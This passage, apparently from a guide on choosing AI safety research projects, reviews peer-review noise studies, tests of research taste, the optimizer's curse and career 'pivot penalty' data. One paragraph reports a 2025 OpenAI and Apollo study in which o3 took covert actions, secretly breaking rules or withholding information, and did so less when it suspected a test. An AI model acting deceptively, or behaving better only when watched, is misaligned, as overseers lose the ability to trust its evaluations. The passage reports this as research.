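The correlations can't show that alignment research speeds up capabilities. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, larger models may do better on both kinds of test even if a particular safety method adds nothing to capability. A high correlation also doesn't show that the method is useless. Ren and colleagues compared models that differed greatly in size and training, and those differences can hide a method's effect even if it is large for any one model.

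A low correlation doesn't prove that a project is safe either. If making models larger doesn't make them harder to jailbreak, progress depends on research, so a student's contribution is more likely to make a difference. But company leaders can easily understand jailbreaks and may delay a model because of them. By Dai's argument, work on a visible problem that only research can solve is the most likely to bring a release forward. Benchmark correlations can help a student find projects with a large effect, but they don't show whether the effect is good.

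Later experiments test safety methods more directly by changing one model and measuring the result, which gives much better evidence that a method works. For example, Chen and colleagues had AI agents improve particular small models, so the agents couldn't raise the score by using a larger one.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be taking a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and a company that looked only at the lower rate could release the model with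 more confidence than the evidence justifies.

### Observations that would move each side

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between Views 1 and 2.

| Question | Would favour View 2 (harm) | Would favour View 1 (help) |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies wait for safety fixes? | Finished models stay unreleased until a new method removes a known fault | Models come out on schedule with faults the company has already documented |
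| Does extra time reduce hidden risk? | During delays, people find serious problems that nobody was testing for | Delays end with the same list of known problems |
| Do the methods carry over? | Fixes fail on stronger models while test scores stay high | Fixes hold on stronger models, in tests the models don't recognise |
| Would other companies join a pause? | One company stops and its rivals soon follow | Rivals hire its staff and speed up |

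The last row matters because a delay achieves less if another company releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Nobody can test this on demand, but a company that tried Irving's limited pause would produce some evidence.

On the first question, even a small sample of releases might change the student's decision. Suppose the student examines ten releases of models with a known fault, and that companies wait for a fix 20% of the time if View 1 is right and 60% of the time if View 2 is right. The student starts with a probability of 0.615 that alignment research lowers the risk. If companies waited in three of the ten cases, that probability rises to 0.88, and the training method's expected choiceworthiness becomes 5.2, above the audit's 3.45. If they waited in four cases, the probability instead falls to 0.56, and if they waited in five, it falls to 0.17.

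Real evidence would be much weaker than this. The 60% and 20% are invented, several of the releases would come from the same company, and companies seldom explain why they chose a date. A long gap between training and release might mean that staff were fixing a fault or that the company was short of chips, and people who took part in the decision would know which.

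## Tests of how well people can judge research in advance

Every decision rule in the three-project example starts from somebody's estimate of what a project will do. Even if the student knew how companies time their releases, they would still have to guess how well a particular training method will work. Several experiments have tested such guesses. Most compare one person's opinion with another's, because opinions are much easier to collect than data on a project's actual effects.

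### Two committees read the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed both reviews. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 accepted by both.

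NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, with two committees judging the same 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 15% of the time.

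The committees did worst at choosing the best papers. One committee picked 29 for talks or special mention and the other picked 25. Only three papers appeared on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

These results seem to extend beyond two years of one conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ICLR records from 2017 to 2025 to estimate the noise in reviews at that conference, another large one in machine learning. When it simulates two committees with three reviewers per paper, they disagree almost exactly as much as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021.

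Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual taste. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

score = *fᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *f* is the quality that all reviewers see, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for private opinion. So once the organisers had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

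Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 414 accepted papers they could trace. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Part of the reason may be that all the accepted papers had fairly high scores, so the scores varied little. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

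A student choosing between projects can use that asymmetry. If two experienced people independently call a proposal weak, the student should probably drop it. If one of them calls it the best idea they have heard all year, that is much weaker evidence of the proposal's quality.

The experiments measure acceptance and citations, though. Cortes and Lawrence warn that even perfect agreement between committees wouldn't mean their decisions were correct. For example, two committees that accepted papers based only on the number of references would always agree.

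### Authors judge their own papers

In 2021 NeurIPS also asked authors how likely each of their submissions was to get in. They overestimated their chances, even though they knew their work better than any reviewer. The median answer was about 70%, and the conference accepted about 26%.

Someone who overrates all their projects equally can still rank them correctly, so overconfidence alone needn't lead to a bad choice between them. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) examined authors' rankings of their own papers by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

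The rates in the 2021 experiment imply that when one committee accepts paper A and rejects paper B, and a second committee also accepts only one of them, the second committee will choose A about 85% of the time. Authors' rankings of their own papers matched the committee's decision only 66% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to authors, since two papers by the same author are probably closer in quality than two papers chosen at random. The authors may also have been right, and the committees wrong, about which paper contributed more. But when co-authors who did the work together rank the same two papers in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong.

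### Scores before and after the work

Somebody choosing a project has only an idea to judge, without the results that a finished paper contains. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well reviewers judge ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

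Reviewers had scored the same ideas in an earlier round, from written proposals. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports how the average scores, on a ten-point scale, changed after someone carried out the ideas.

| Score | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
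| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards the experts' ideas scored higher, at 4.78 against 4.13, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The most obvious explanation is that reviewers of a bare idea have to guess how the experiments will turn out, and they guess more generously when the proposal is well written. How the model's ideas were selected could also have contributed. The system generated 4,000 seed ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to find the strongest. Selecting from so many ideas favours those that sound good, including many that won't work.

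The experts' average scores hardly changed on three of the four measures, but reviewers may still have misjudged individual expert ideas, because ideas that did better than expected could have offset ones that did worse.

In a more direct test of prediction, also from 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked experts and a language model which of each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers had trained the model for the task and given it access to earlier papers. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, and the model was right 64.4% of the time. Because the ideas had all been published, the experts had to choose between plausible ones, which is harder than spotting hopeless ones. Most students choosing a project are in the same position, since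 their supervisors have already discarded the hopeless ideas.

### Judging AI safety proposals

The test closest to the student's choice is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures how well AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. A language model wrote 135 proposals, using questions taken mostly from 93 real proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

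Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the others' only 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and, after discussion, felt strongly confident about both. They estimate that other experienced researchers would share that researcher's preference 77% of the time. A stricter method, which compares only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

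The 77% therefore describes unusually clear cases, and 53% is the better guide for a typical pair in the original set. The proposals all came from one system that had already filtered them for quality, so they may have been closer in quality than a student's real options. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. Someone who spent a week on each might do better, but nobody has tested that.

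Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the AI models, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered its question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Nearly all the other models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents.

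Models do much better when experimental results determine who was right. In *TasteVal* (2026), people and models compete to design and interpret experiments under the same limits on time and computing power, with the same AI model writing the code for everyone. The 24 experts had recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best model beat the standard set by the best expert attempt.

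The difference between the two findings has at least two possible explanations. Models may be poor at judging a proposal before any results come in but good at learning from results once they do. Or they may judge proposals reasonably well but disagree with the ten researchers whose preferences are all that *TASTE* can measure. *TastyBench* instead tested how well models predict how quickly papers gain citations, and found that models close to the frontier were bad at it, though its creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of research taste.

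Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work.

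### Can anyone foresee the harm?

None of these experiments measures whether a project makes the world better or worse. If View 2 is right, a student who reliably picks the more effective training method is picking the more harmful one. The *TASTE* scale runs from the quality of a typical language model's proposal to that of a full-time safety researcher's, so it can't show that a well-designed project does harm. All ten researchers also came from AI safety organisations, where probably few people hold View 2.

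The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers limited evidence about judging harm. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. That is more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but only one committee flagged the other 39 of the 42 flagged papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about what they should flag. The flags also covered matters such as consent and research conduct, which have little to do with a paper's long-run effects.

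Since 2020, NeurIPS has asked authors in various ways to consider the consequences of their work. Other researchers have catalogued what the authors wrote, but no study seems to have checked years later which predicted harms occurred.

Language models can produce lists of possible harms. In 2023, Zana Buçinca and colleagues described AHA!, a system that asks crowd workers and a language model to suggest ways an AI product could hurt different people. They examined 4,113 suggested harms for five products and found that people and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone. They assessed whether the suggestions were meaningful but didn't measure whether the harms occurred.

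OpenAI's forecast of harm from its language model GPT-2 shows why such a check is difficult. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of the model, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A few years later, people were using far better models for all three purposes. Whether the forecast was right depends on when someone checks it and on how much of the later misuse would have happened without GPT-2. Nobody can observe how much that is, so any study of old papers would have to estimate it.

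### Why the best-looking project is usually overrated

Noisy estimates bias choices toward overestimated projects, because people choose the project with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is partly the result of luck.

Suppose ten projects are each worth exactly 3, and the student's estimate of each is independently 2 or 4, with equal probability. The estimates are correct on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is 4, in which case the student will choose a project that looks worth 4 and get 3. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The unilateralist's curse works in a similar way, but it arises when many people judge the same project.

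In a more realistic example, the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have random errors of the same size. Two independent estimates of one project then have a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' average scores at NeurIPS in 2014. All the figures below are averages.

| Projects considered | Estimate for the best-looking project | Its true value | True value of the real best |
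|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

Comparing more projects still helps, because the chosen one is truly better on average. But the disappointment also grows, from 0.60 with three projects to about 1.45 with thirty.

The correction is to move each estimate *x* towards *m*, the average value of similar projects:

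corrected estimate = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × *T*² / (*T*² + *E*²)

Here *T* is the standard deviation of the true values and *E* is the standard deviation of the errors. They are equal in the table, so the student should halve each estimate's distance from the average.

The correction leaves the order of the estimates unchanged if they are all equally uncertain, but it can change the choice when one project is harder to judge than another. The optimistic student described earlier valued the training method at 3.99 and the audit at 3.45. Suppose similar projects are worth 2 on average. The student can check an audit's effects within a few years, so the correction might keep 80% of the audit's distance from the average but only 50% of the method's. The corrected values are 3.16 for the audit and 3.00 for the method, so the audit now ranks higher.

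The correction matters even more when judging whether a project helps or harms. Suppose a type of research does as much good as harm on average, and that errors in estimating its effects are three times as large as the real differences between projects. Among ten projects, the highest estimate would be about 4.9 times the typical real difference. The real effect of a project with that estimate would average only about 0.5 on the same scale, and the chance that it does harm would be about 30%. The multiple of three is invented, and it may well be too low, given how little anyone knows about long-run effects.

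### Cheap aids to judgement

The simplest way to reduce noise is to collect several opinions before the reviewers hear each other's. In the example with ten projects, choosing by the average of three independent estimates instead of a single estimate raises the expected true value of the chosen project from 1.09 to 1.33.

Averaging reviewers' scores helped NeurIPS less than expected. If reviewers' private opinions were independent, Cortes and Lawrence's model implies that the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Evidently, either reviewers on the same committee shared some errors or the model leaves something out. A student who wants three useful opinions should probably avoid asking three people from the same laboratory.

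Discussion by itself seems to add surprisingly little. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores rose from 0.575 to 0.586 after the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers. In *TASTE*, agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53% before it to 49% afterwards.

Agreement improved only among researchers who said they were strongly confident, rising from 59% before discussion (76 comparisons) to 68% after (65 comparisons). With so few comparisons, the gain could easily be chance. Discussing a proposal is still worthwhile, if only because someone may have misread it. But a student who is still unsure afterward should treat the two projects as roughly tied.

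Discussion has worked better on questions with known answers. In 2018 Joaquín Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,180 people at a live event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Most people have some rough knowledge of tall buildings to share, but it is less clear what knowledge a group could pool about the effects of a new training method.

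**Imagining failure.** In a *premortem*, people suppose that a project has already failed and explain why. Christiano's list of ways his research might have turned out badly came from a similar exercise. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people give more reasons for an event when they are told that it definitely happened. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't check whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show that premortems improve foresight, though advocates often cite it as proof.

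In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That could help people as overconfident as the NeurIPS authors, but lowering confidence in every project doesn't help anyone choose between them. A premortem is probably most useful for finding changes to a project, such as the agreement to publish an audit's results even if they are bad.

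Before the 2014 NeurIPS results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median answer on a public forecasting site was about 30%. The result was 26%, which still surprised many people. Without the written forecasts, people could easily have believed afterwards that nobody had expected so much disagreement.

Good evidence shows that people can improve at forecasting. In tournaments on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probability made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. The tournament questions had clear answers, usually within a year. Nobody appears to have tested whether researchers who write down predictions go on to choose better projects.

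The habit takes little effort and can quickly expose a large error. Suppose a student gives each of five experiments a 70% chance of success, and at most one succeeds. If the estimates were right, a result that bad would have only a 3% chance of happening. A student as overconfident as the typical NeurIPS author would get one about 60% of the time.

To find out whether the work does good, a student needs to predict what other people will do, because predictions about the student's own experiments don't test this. Examples are "a company will adopt this method by next December" and "the next model with a documented fault will come out before anyone fixes the fault". The student can check these predictions within a year or two, and they concern the behaviour on which Views 1 and 2 differ.

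## Career records: what happens when researchers change topic

A student who writes down predictions may find after a year that AI companies behave in line with View 2, or that another project now looks much better than their own. To use that knowledge, they have to change topic. The earlier estimate of that knowledge's value relied on invented penalties for switching, and raising the penalty from 1 point to 3 removed most of the value. Large studies of scientists' careers give a better idea of the real penalty, but they measure success by things like citations, admissions and prizes, so they can't show whether anyone's research did good.

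### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, compared 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 with their authors' earlier work. For each author, they counted how often the papers of the previous three years cited each journal, then did the same for the new paper. They defined the *pivot size* as

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts, treated as vectors. A pivot of 0 means that the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means that it cites none of them. Suppose an author's earlier papers cite journal A 80 times and journal B 60 times, and the new paper cites journal B 30 times and journal C 40 times. Then *a* · *b* is 60 × 30 = 1,800, the vectors have lengths of 100 and 50, and the pivot size is 1 − 1,800/5,000 = 0.64.

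Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Hits made up 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% of those with the largest. This *pivot penalty* appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields they examined, and in most fields it has grown steeper over time.

The true penalty may be larger, because large pivots are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Journals eventually published nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots, but only two-thirds of those with the largest. If publication rates were the same in the main sample, about 1.5% of the largest pivots would become hits.

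### Who moves, and when

Part of the penalty for changing topic comes from differences between people who move and people who stay. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found that physicists with highly cited past papers were less likely to change area in their next paper. Successful researchers have a good reason to stay, so those who move will look worse on average even if moving does no damage.

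Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same person. Across all researchers' papers from 2005 to 2010, a pivot of 1 was associated with a chance of a hit 7.5 percentage points lower than a pivot of 0. The gap was 4.1 points between papers by the same person, and 3.1 points between papers by the same person in the same journal. So nearly half of the raw gap reflects differences between the researchers who change topic and those who don't. The remaining gap could still overstate the effect of changing topic, since people may change topic just when their work is going badly.

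Retractions allow a better test because they push people off a topic for reasons outside their control. Hill and colleagues compared 18,505 researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction, but hadn't written it, with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot rose by 0.037 relative to the second group's, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

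If changing topic caused that entire fall, a pivot of 1 would lower the hit rate by about 19 points, but even the smallest pivots have a hit rate below 19%. The retraction probably did other damage too, for example by making what these researchers already knew less useful. Similarly, a student who learns that their topic is harmful would find some of their knowledge less useful before they start on anything new.

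COVID-19 instead drew researchers towards a topic. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 COVID papers from 2020. These were too recent to have many citations, so they scored each paper by how often its journal had published highly cited work in the past. COVID teams were 28% larger than usual for their fields and included unusually many new collaborators, which should help people who lack expertise. Even so, authors whose earlier work was further from COVID tended to publish in lower-scoring journals, in both large and small teams and with or without a grant.

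The penalty appeared in 59.5% of fields for COVID papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Strong demand for research on the virus may have protected some newcomers. But some of these fields had as few as 20 papers, and with so little data a field can easily show no penalty by chance.

### What a hit leaves out

Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report one evaluator's review of an earlier draft of the pivot study. The evaluator praised the study's data and breadth, but thought it neglected the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards might explain the results. The evaluator also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field. The published supplement addresses the last two concerns fairly well. The penalty remains when Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, and when they measure distance with 154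 broad fields.

A researcher who changes topic may bring a method that improves other people's papers, and the researcher's own citation count won't reflect most of that benefit. Hill and colleagues also looked beyond academic citations. They found that patents cite high-pivot papers less often, and that high-pivot patents add less to the stock-market value of the companies that own them. The penalty for pivoting therefore isn't just academic snobbery, but neither cit

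ations nor share prices measure whether the work helps anyone.

The career studies are therefore evidence about how large a project's effect will be after a researcher changes topic, but not about whether that effect will be good or bad. If the project is harmful, the penalty for changing topic is welcome because it reduces the harm.

### Moving at the start of a career

The pivot study covers only researchers with at least five papers, so it excludes students choosing a first project. Among the researchers it covers, two comparisons of career stages give opposite results. Across everyone, the penalty grows by about a tenth of a percentage point with each year of a career. But when Hill and colleagues compared researchers with themselves, and included only people with exactly five papers in the previous three years, the penalty was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career and 3.1 points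 after ten. That difference could easily be chance, and people who publish five papers in their first three years are unusual beginners. The safest conclusion is that being early in a career doesn't remove the penalty.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university. About 38.5% of applicants wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree, and about 15% of all applicants were admitted. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, the average move between fields was associated with a chance of admission 0.80 percentage points lower, about the same drop as would be expected from a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

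A letter from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of this small penalty, though the effect was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance. Such a letter may reassure a committee that the applicant understands what the move involves.

Students who had changed field also took longer to finish. At any given time, they were about 10.7% less likely to graduate than those who had stayed. If 30% of the students who stayed would finish in the coming year, about 27% of those who moved would. Xiang and colleagues can't say that moving caused the delay, since people who like novelty might be more likely both to change field and to leave a programme.

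The students who moved published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues score each paper by its distance from the author's recent work. A physicist who starts a doctorate in biology and stays there makes one large move and then many small ones, so later papers wouldn't carry a large penalty. If this explanation is right, much of the penalty for moving is temporary, and someone who moves early has more years to recover.

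### New to the field or new to the researcher

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) studied research that was new to the field, not just to the researcher, using 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry. It treated two chemicals as linked when they appeared in the same paper. Of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% had already been published, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

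Riskier projects drew more citations. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A new-link project therefore needs at least 76% (8.38/11.00) of a safe project's chance of publication to earn as many citations on average, and a new-chemical project needs at least 65%. If the safe project has an 80% chance, the riskier projects need chances of about 61% and 52%.

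Foster and colleagues conclude that the extra citations probably don't make up for the risk, because they doubt that risky projects succeed often enough. They couldn't check this, since failed projects leave no papers. They also found that winners of scientific prizes had made new links and introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. But a student has time for only one thesis, so a high average across many risky projects is little help if their own project fails.

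Novel papers do better than average in this study, while papers with large pivots do worse in the other. Hill and colleagues help explain the difference in their supplement, where they account for whether a paper combines journals in unusual ways. Novel combinations are associated with more hits, but the pivot penalty hardly changes. The best prospect therefore seems to be a question new to the field, asked by someone who already knows the field well. The carry-over test would be that kind of project for a student who already trains language models.

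### Many small moves

Yang and colleagues separately measured how often scientists changed research area and how far they moved. Their main analysis covers 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers. The first score was the share of a physicist's papers in an area that none of their previous five papers covered. The second was the average distance between a paper's topics and those of the previous five, based on how often topics occur together.

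The most successful group, about 14% of physicists, changed area often but didn't go far. Yang and colleagues call them "conservative adventurers". After adjusting for differences such as earlier success, they estimate that this group's later papers drew up to 19% more citations than those of physicists who rarely changed area but went far when they did, and about 10% more than everyone else's. They found the same pattern in chemistry and biomedicine.

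In both this study and the pivot study, larger changes of topic are associated with fewer citations. Some earlier studies also reported that frequent switching is bad in itself. In the physics data, that association almost disappears when scientists with similar past success are compared, so it may only reflect that successful scientists tend to switch less often. The main weakness is that only scientists with at least ten papers were included, which leaves out anyone whose career ended early because they changed topic.

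The order of varied and focused work may matter too. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked for "hot streaks", periods in which a person's best works come close together. They measured how evenly each of 20,040 scientists spread their papers over topics. A spell of varied work followed by a spell of focused work coincided with the start of a hot streak 19.2% more often than chance would predict. Either kind of work without the other coincided with one less often than chance would predict.

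The chemist John Fenn, for example, worked on many subjects before concentrating on electrospray ionization, a way of preparing large molecules for weighing, which won him a Nobel Prize.

Liu and colleagues suggest that exploring helps people find good ideas, which they then develop by focusing. But a discovery also gives people a reason to focus. If Fenn had found nothing, he might have kept trying other subjects, and his career would count as exploration without a streak. A student can't get the benefit just by specialising on a fixed date. The result is compatible with the pivot penalty, since exploration can produce several forgettable papers before a good one.

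### Why successful risk-takers are poor guides

Students often take advice from people whose bold choices worked. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) uses a simulation to show why such people may be prominent even when bold choices do worse on average. The simulation starts with 100 laboratories, about half conservative and half risky. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 unit of credit per success. Risky laboratories earn more per success but succeed less often, and each has its own success rate.

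In each round, the simulation takes a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest. It then takes another sample, and the laboratory with the most credit from that sample founds a new one, as when a famous professor's student gets a job. Strategies spread only because some laboratories place more students, not because anyone in the model chooses a strategy to suit the rewards.

In one set of runs, where a risky success was worth 10 units, the average risky laboratory earned about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative one, yet each type took over equally often. This was because only the best laboratories started new ones. About a third of the risky laboratories could never succeed, but the best of them earned up to 1.8 units a round. Stronger competition for places favoured risk even more. Under these conditions, nearly all the risk-takers whose students got jobs would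 have succeeded with their own risky projects.

Risky science spreads more easily if students can inherit their supervisor's success. Someone trained in a routine method can usually go on using it, but a student of Einstein can't count on having ideas as good as his. In the runs with a payoff of 10, students from risky laboratories therefore started with a new success rate instead of their supervisor's. In other runs, where a risky success was worth 7 units, O'Connor varied the chance that these students kept their supervisor's rate. Conservative science tended to win when that chance was low, and risky science won more often as it rose. The model is deliberately simple and doesn't estimate what happens in any real field. It suggests that a supervisor's record with bold projects is a reason to work with that supervisor only if the student can learn what made those projects work.

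### Moves within AI

The pivot study is less reliable for AI than for most sciences because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. Publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher can seem to change topic by citing this year's conference instead of last year's. Larger pivots go with more hits in only a few fields, including three small computing fields, one of which is distributed computing. In the larger computing fields, as in most fields, larger pivots go with fewer hits.

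MATS, a training programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, surveyed people who had taken part in its first four rounds and published the results in 2024. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and one was working on capabilities. But fewer than half of the former participants replied, so the true share in safety work could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%, depending on what the others were doing. MATS had also picked people who already wanted to work on safety, so the survey can't show how many would have entered the field without the programme, or what they gave up to do so.

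AI tools may also affect which topics people choose. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as other scientists and advanced faster in their careers, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The range of topics shrank modestly, by about 5%. The study covers the natural sciences, where AI works best on questions that already have plenty of data. AI safety researchers could face a similar pull towards faults that already have a benchmark.

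The same tools may make it easier to change topic. Nearly all the career records above predate AI agents that can write most of a project's code. If a newcomer can leave much of the programming to an agent, most of the effort goes into learning which questions are worth asking and which results to distrust. Nobody seems to have measured whether the pivot penalty has fallen as a result.

### Cheap moves and expensive ones

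Researchers probably lose the least when they move between neighbouring topics that share a literature. The pivot study gives three examples from COVID research. A virologist who already worked on coronaviruses had a pivot of 0.18, and a vaccine researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza had a pivot of 0.51. A mathematician who went from modelling the spread of crime in cities to forecasting the spread of the virus had a pivot of 0.95.

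The mathematician's case is relevant to a student who hopes to apply the same methods to a new question. Models of crime and infection have a lot in common, but research on the two subjects appears in different journals, so the study counts a move between them as one of the largest possible. The data therefore can't show that such moves are easy. Knowing the methods probably saves time, but the newcomer still has to learn what has already been found in the field and which problems its researchers care about.

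Changing topic seems to be expensive for scientists with established laboratories. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used responses to calls for research from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to redirect a scientist, and concluded that "the switching costs of science are large." According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a fairly small change takes an extra $1 million a year. Scientists responded much more to calls that were close to their current work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. A doctoral student has no laboratory to re-equip or staff to retrain, so these figures are a poor guide to what a student's move would cost, but they are a good reason to change topic before acquiring a laboratory.

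We can roughly estimate the switching cost *s* from these findings by making the crude assumption that a project's value falls in proportion to its chance of being a hit. Hill and colleagues estimate that this chance is about 40% lower when researchers enter a new field. If alignment research lowers the risk, the training method is worth 6.85 points, so a student who moves to it from the audit would lose about 2.7 of them. Finding out whether alignment research helps would then be worth only about 0.4 points. If nearly half of the drop comes from differences between researchers who switch and those who don't, as the comparisons within careers suggest, *s* is about 1.5 and finding out is worth about 1.2.

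Leaving a harmful project is worthwhile almost regardless of how much a researcher loses by switching. If alignment research brings catastrophe sooner, a student who stopped working on the training method and then achieved nothing would still leave the world 7.45 points better off than by staying.

The loss from switching topics can also change where the student should start. The carry-over test and the training method use the same models and much of the same literature, while the audit belongs to a field whose members seldom write papers with safety researchers. Suppose the student loses 0.5 points by moving between the test and the method, and 2 points by moving between the audit and either of them. If the student will learn during the first year whether alignment research helps, starting on the carry-over test is worth about 4.5 points and starting on the audit about 4.3, even though the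 audit is the better project for a student who can never switch. If the student lost 2 points with every move, the audit would be the better place to start, by 4.3 to 3.5.

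## How AI researchers actually decide

The student in the three-project example can choose any of the projects and has time to compare them. Few researchers have that much freedom. In interviews, researchers say that money, staff and access to data had largely determined their choices before anyone asked whether the work would do good.

### What makes a project possible

For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on making AI systems fair. The paper uses an idea from Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories and argued that a research problem is "doable" only if the experiment, the laboratory and the outside world fit together. A fairer model for loan decisions, for example, needs a sound method, staff who can build it and a bank that will share its data.

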